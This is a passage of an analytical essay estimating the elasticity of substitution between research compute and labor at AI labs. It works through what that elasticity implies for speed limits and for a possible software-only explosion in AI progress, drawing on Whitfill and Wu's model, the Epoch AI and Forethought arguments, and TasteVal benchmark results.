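The estimate of σ from MiniMax's most recent figures depends heavily on how w/r changed between the two nine-month periods. If w/r rose by 10%, σ is 3.9. If it doubled, σ is 1.4. If it fell by 10%, because pay stagnated or the company had to pay more for scarce chips, the formula gives −1.6, which is impossible. The next most useful addition to the accounts would be a separate line for experiments, followed by research headcount by skill level.

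American companies' disclosures don't yet fill these gaps. The figures Downing reported from Anthropic's listing document imply that research and training compute together cost more than $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026, over 30 times what MiniMax spent on training in nine months of 2025. To calculate S, an economist would need to subtract final training runs from Anthropic's total and find its research pay for the same six months. Estimating σ would also require the same breakdown for a second period and the prices Anthropic paid.

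The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from a budget, so they lack the consistent definitions from year to year that audited accounts would provide. SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, but its company-wide R&D figures would be of little use even if they separated pay from computing, because the pay figure would cover rocket engineers as well as AI researchers. An estimate for xAI would need separate pay and computing figures for the AI business alone.

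## What the elasticity implies if AI does the research

The estimates of σ from lab spending all come from years when labs gained compute faster than researchers. If AI systems take over the research, labor will grow faster than compute. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input will still limit progress, but that input will then be compute.

### How the bottleneck reverses

Suppose a lab spends equally on research compute and researchers, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.714. This is close to Oberfield and Raval's 0.71 for American manufacturing, and it makes the exponent ρ equal to −0.4. If the lab minimizes costs, each input's share of spending equals its output elasticity, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. So 1% more of either input initially adds 0.50% to research effort, and these gains change as the mix of inputs changes.

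| Inputs | Gain from 1% more compute | Gain from 1% more labor |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Ten times the compute | 0.28% | 0.72% |
| Ten times the labor | 0.72% | 0.28% |
| A thousand times the labor | 0.94% | 0.06% |

Cheaper operations have been moving labs toward the second row, where researchers are the bottleneck. Automating research would move them toward the last two rows, where an extra researcher adds little because there are too few chips to test the researcher's ideas.

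A fall in the price of research labor also reverses the meaning of a shift in spending. A rising compute share suggests that the inputs are substitutes when compute gets cheaper, but complements when research labor does, because the lab is then spending relatively more on the input that has become scarce. At a σ of 0.714, a tenfold fall in the price of research labor would raise compute's share from 50% to 66%. An economist who assumed that compute was getting cheaper would wrongly conclude that σ was above 1.

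Once AI systems do all the research, the same chips can run either experiments or automated researchers. The relative price w/r is then the compute needed to run one automated researcher, and the spending ratio S is the lab's split of chips between the two uses.

### The speed limit with compute fixed

Suppose a lab's research compute stays fixed while its research labor grows to m times today's level. If compute's spending share today is s, the CES function gives

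research effort relative to today = [s + (1−s) × m^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so m^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. What remains is a ceiling:

limit = s^(1/ρ) = s^(σ/(σ−1))

At a σ of 0.714, research effort can rise to at most 5.7 times today's level if compute's share is 50%, and 2.7 times if it is 67%. A larger compute share lowers the limit because more of today's effort already depends on the input that can't grow. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress, the same limits apply to the pace. They are lower if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

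The next table shows research effort for several values of σ, starting from a 50% compute share.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.714 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | None |

With a σ of 0.714, ten times the labor yields about 2.4 times the research effort, compared with 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas, so it would be hard to infer σ from the early gains from automation. Forethought concludes from a similar calculation that values between 0.83 and 1 give much the same result until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, a σ of 0.83 gives only a third of the Cobb-Douglas figure when labor has grown 1,000-fold.

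The limit is also sensitive to compute's share. OpenAI's 2024 budget implied a share of 59%, or about 75% with a broader definition of research spending. At a σ of 0.714, those shares put the limit at 3.7 and 2.1. If labs don't minimize costs, spending shares are the wrong input. One critic's guesses about the returns to researchers and chips at Anthropic imply a compute weight of 29%, which would put the limit at 22.

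### Conditions for explosive growth

A speed limit describes what happens when labor arrives from outside. If AI systems improve the algorithms that they themselves run on, each improvement also adds research labor, and progress might keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu represent this loop with two equations:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

L = H + A × K_inf / c

- A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
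- θ sets the overall productivity of research.
- φ measures how past progress affects new progress. Below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. Above 1, it is easier.
- F is research effort, and γ is compute's weight in it, as before.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how much is lost when researchers work in parallel.
- H is human labor, K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute one of them needs when A is 1. Better algorithms let the same chips run more of them.

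Dividing the first equation by A gives the growth rate, θ × A^(φ−1) × F^λ. Growth is explosive if this rate keeps rising as A rises, even though the lab adds no chips or people.

| σ | Research effort as A grows | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | Grows as A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | Eventually grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 |

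Suppose φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8. If σ is above 1, φ + λ is 1.2, and each doubling of A eventually raises the growth rate by 15%. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of one half, φ + λ/2 is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%. If σ is below 1, research effort stops growing, and each doubling eventually lowers the growth rate by about a third. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion with σ below 1 requires φ above 1. They consider that fairly implausible, because progress could then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

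An explosion is also harder to get when σ is exactly 1 than when it is above 1. Economists often combine the other two parameters into the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ), which is the number of times algorithmic quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With σ above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1. With σ equal to 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when compute has half the weight. Tadepalli collects published estimates with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Three of these exceed 1 and none exceeds 2, though some of their ranges extend well past 2.

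### When better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

In Whitfill and Wu's equations, better algorithms increase the supply of AI researchers but leave the supply of experiments unchanged. Counting effective compute, as Forethought prefers, makes A multiply both inputs. If the researchers are also all AI systems, constant returns to scale imply

F(A × K, A × K_inf / c) = A × F(K, K_inf / c)

Research effort then grows in proportion to A for any σ, and the condition for explosive growth is φ + λ > 1 in all three cases. Since both inputs grow at the same rate, the lab never has to replace one with the other.

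Whitfill accepted this point when a reader raised it, and called it an update to his views. He then worked out what happens if efficiency improves separately for experiments and for AI labor. If σ is below 1, the slower kind of efficiency holds back the faster one, so an explosion requires both to have returns high enough to explode on their own, whereas if σ is above 1, only one needs to. Whether σ is above or below 1 therefore matters only when one kind has high enough returns and the other doesn't.

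One reader pointed out that experiments mostly use compute for training, while AI systems doing research mostly use it to run finished models, and there is no obvious reason for the two uses to become cheaper at the same rate. The difference in rates might shrink if experiments increasingly consist of running models to generate data.

The concession doesn't extend to near-frontier experiments, because A cancels out when calculating how many of them a lab can run. A lab could get around this for a while by keeping its best model at a fixed level of capability. As the cost of training such a model fell, the lab could run more experiments near that level, though they might reveal little about more capable models.

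### The case for a compute limit and the case against

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that limited compute would stop a software-only explosion. Its main evidence is the manufacturing elasticity of about 0.7. At that value, it argues, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also notes that, of the fields studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, at three to four times a year each. It adds that decades of better programming tools have automated much of the coding in research without dramatically speeding it up.

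The matching growth rates suggest that experiments matter, but as Epoch AI acknowledges, they can't show whether labor could replace experiments. The history of programming tools is about a different elasticity, how well some research tasks replace others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers more direct support. In it, a University of Chicago team uses a literature review and some small tests to argue that the largest past advances in algorithms took a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from small versions.

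Forethought was unsure how Epoch AI arrived at its tenfold figure, but Whitfill and Wu's equations give one way to derive it. With research compute fixed, the growth rate rises only while r multiplied by labor's output elasticity is greater than 1. Suppose r is 3, a generous value, and compute and labor start with equal shares. Acceleration then stops when labor's elasticity falls to one third. At a σ of 0.714, this happens once AI labor, and with it algorithmic efficiency, has grown 5.7-fold. If λ is 1, the growth rate peaks only about 15% above its starting level. With an r of 2 or less, it never rises. With an r of 3 and a σ of 0.83, the acceleration would last until efficiency had improved 32-fold.

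In Forethought's note, Davidson reasons from the speed limit back to σ. The economic estimates he had heard of correspond to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. He finds a cap below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given how much an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do to save compute. Ruling out caps below about 30 would put σ above 0.83.

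This argument depends on the intuition about the cap, and Davidson grants that a skeptic could accept a low one. It also assumes a 50% compute share. With OpenAI's 75% share, a cap of at least 30 would require a σ of at least 0.92. Because the same intuition implies such different values of σ for two plausible shares, it can't give a precise estimate of σ.

The two sides disagree less about how likely a software-only explosion is than about the elasticity. Epoch AI says there is no good estimate of σ for AI research and calls such an explosion unlikely by default. Davidson puts the chance at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

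### From small changes in the mix to thousandfold ones

One critic argued against a low σ using the history of AI research, which covers a much wider range of input mixes than the studies both sides borrow from. The critic estimated that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labor for frontier research grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

Compute per unit of labor therefore rose roughly 30,000-fold. If σ is 0.714 and the two output elasticities are equal today, 1% more labor would have raised research effort by less than 0.02% at the start of that period. Researchers would have been almost useless, which is hard to believe. If σ is 0.91, the figure is a more reasonable 0.26%. Davidson found the argument compelling against the simple version of the model and moved further toward a σ above 0.83. The argument assumes that methods didn't change, but they changed a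 great deal over those 13 years.

Davidson replied that the history looks different if you count near-frontier experiments, whose number has probably stayed level or fallen slightly. He guesses that research labor, adjusted for quality and duplication, has grown only about tenfold. A σ of 0.714 is consistent with a tenfold change in the ratio of research labor to experiments that leaves both inputs useful.

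The unit used to measure compute also determines how far automation would take a lab outside past experience. In the trends behind the four-lab estimates, operations per researcher grew about fourfold a year. A thousandfold increase in labor with fixed chips would only return that ratio to its level about five years earlier, although labs were then trying to improve much smaller models. If compute is measured in near-frontier experiments instead, the same increase in labor would push compute per researcher far below any level labs have experienced.

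A lab in that position would presumably reorganize its work around abundant labor, as firms seem to do over the long run. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might do this in days or weeks instead of years, in which case the long-run σ would apply almost from the start. But learning new ways to work takes time partly because experiments take time to finish, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten that wait.

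### Better and faster researchers

We can learn little from spending data about AI systems that are better at research than any human or think much faster. In a CES function, a researcher who does everything twice as fast counts as two researchers and faces the same limit on how fast research can go.

One objection to this is a thought experiment about a lab with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. If that lab would make progress at a tenth of OpenAI's pace, then by symmetry a staff that was ten times faster and uniformly excellent should make progress at ten times the pace. But a CES function with a σ of 0.714 isn't symmetric in that way. Starting from equal shares, cutting labor to a tenth reduces research effort to about a quarter, while multiplying labor by ten raises it only 2.4-fold. So a large slowdown from slower,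 weaker staff wouldn't imply a similarly large speedup from faster, better staff.

Greater skill, unlike a larger number of researchers, can get more out of each experiment. A researcher who learns as much from one run as others learn from two has in effect doubled the lab's research compute, which raises the limit that compute places on the speed of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability directly in AI models, using eight open-ended research tasks such as choosing training data for a small language model. In each run, the model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out on a single H100 chip with a budget of 40 chip-hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that needed half the chip-hours to match the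 expert's score had a compute multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then.

If a multiplier of 2.3 carried over to a whole lab, the speed limit would rise from 5.7-fold to 13-fold. Ten times the labor would then yield 4.3 times the research effort instead of 2.4. A fixed improvement in the use of compute raises the limit only once, so the multiplier would have to keep growing to prevent a bottleneck for long.

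One reason to doubt that it would carry over in full is that the tasks came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Another reason is that experiments on a single chip can't show whether a result holds in a run thousands of times larger, where the case for a compute limit is strongest.

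The models' final scores improved much more slowly than their multipliers, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Progress on these tasks slows as the hours pass, so a model that reaches the expert's score in half the time doesn't necessarily finish with twice the score. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the human experts' submissions.

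One of their side experiments comes closer to measuring substitution. They required Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had written a large amount of text or received the result. The extra thinking made it 1.38 times as efficient with compute, so it could reach the same score with about 28% fewer chip-hours, but the total cost was 53% higher. Here labor replaces experiments while output stays fixed, as in the definition of σ. But the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the effect may be zero. Estimating σ would also require several such trades, to show how quickly the savings shrink as the model thinks longer.

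Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into two forecasting models. In the AI Futures Model, which simulates how fast AI might automate its own development, the chance that better research judgment alone would sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations because the results depend on assuming that large-scale research would benefit at the same rate, and that models would learn to choose worthwhile problems as quickly as they have learned to design experiments.

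The second was the three-input model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had left research judgment for later work. If AI directs every experiment and nothing is spent on human researchers, progress sustains itself over most of the plausible parameter range, for almost any split of spending between experiments and AI researchers. The split matters little because better models then improve both inputs, much as better algorithms do in Whitfill and Wu's equations when compute is measured as effective compute. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

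### Models that drop the two-input CES function

One recent proposal avoids the CES function for compute and labor by multiplying a power of compute by a power of labor and letting better algorithms raise the productivity of each. An explosion then depends on whether those gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The proposal's advocate argues that the CES function describes output at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how discoveries accumulate, but Whitfill and Wu's equations already place a CES function inside such a process. Multiplying powers of the two inputs also fixes σ at 1, which settles by assumption how well labor can replace compute.

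Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of 0.61 between them, so human-only tasks limit progress at any given time. An explosion is still possible because better AI keeps shrinking the set of human-only tasks. It requires AI to take over tasks quickly enough, and the amount of work AI gets out of each chip to more than double whenever cumulative research doubles.

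Tadepalli estimates that the first condition holds comfortably and the second barely holds, with efficiency rising about 2.1-fold for each doubling of research. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the parameters from their plausible ranges. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while uncertainty about the elasticity accounted for only 2%.

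The elasticity in this model is between research tasks, and the only compute in it runs AI researchers, so that 2% doesn't show that σ is unimportant. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out compute for experiments and notes that it could still be a bottleneck. If it were added, its importance wouldn't shrink as AI learned new tasks, unless AI also learned to do without experiments.
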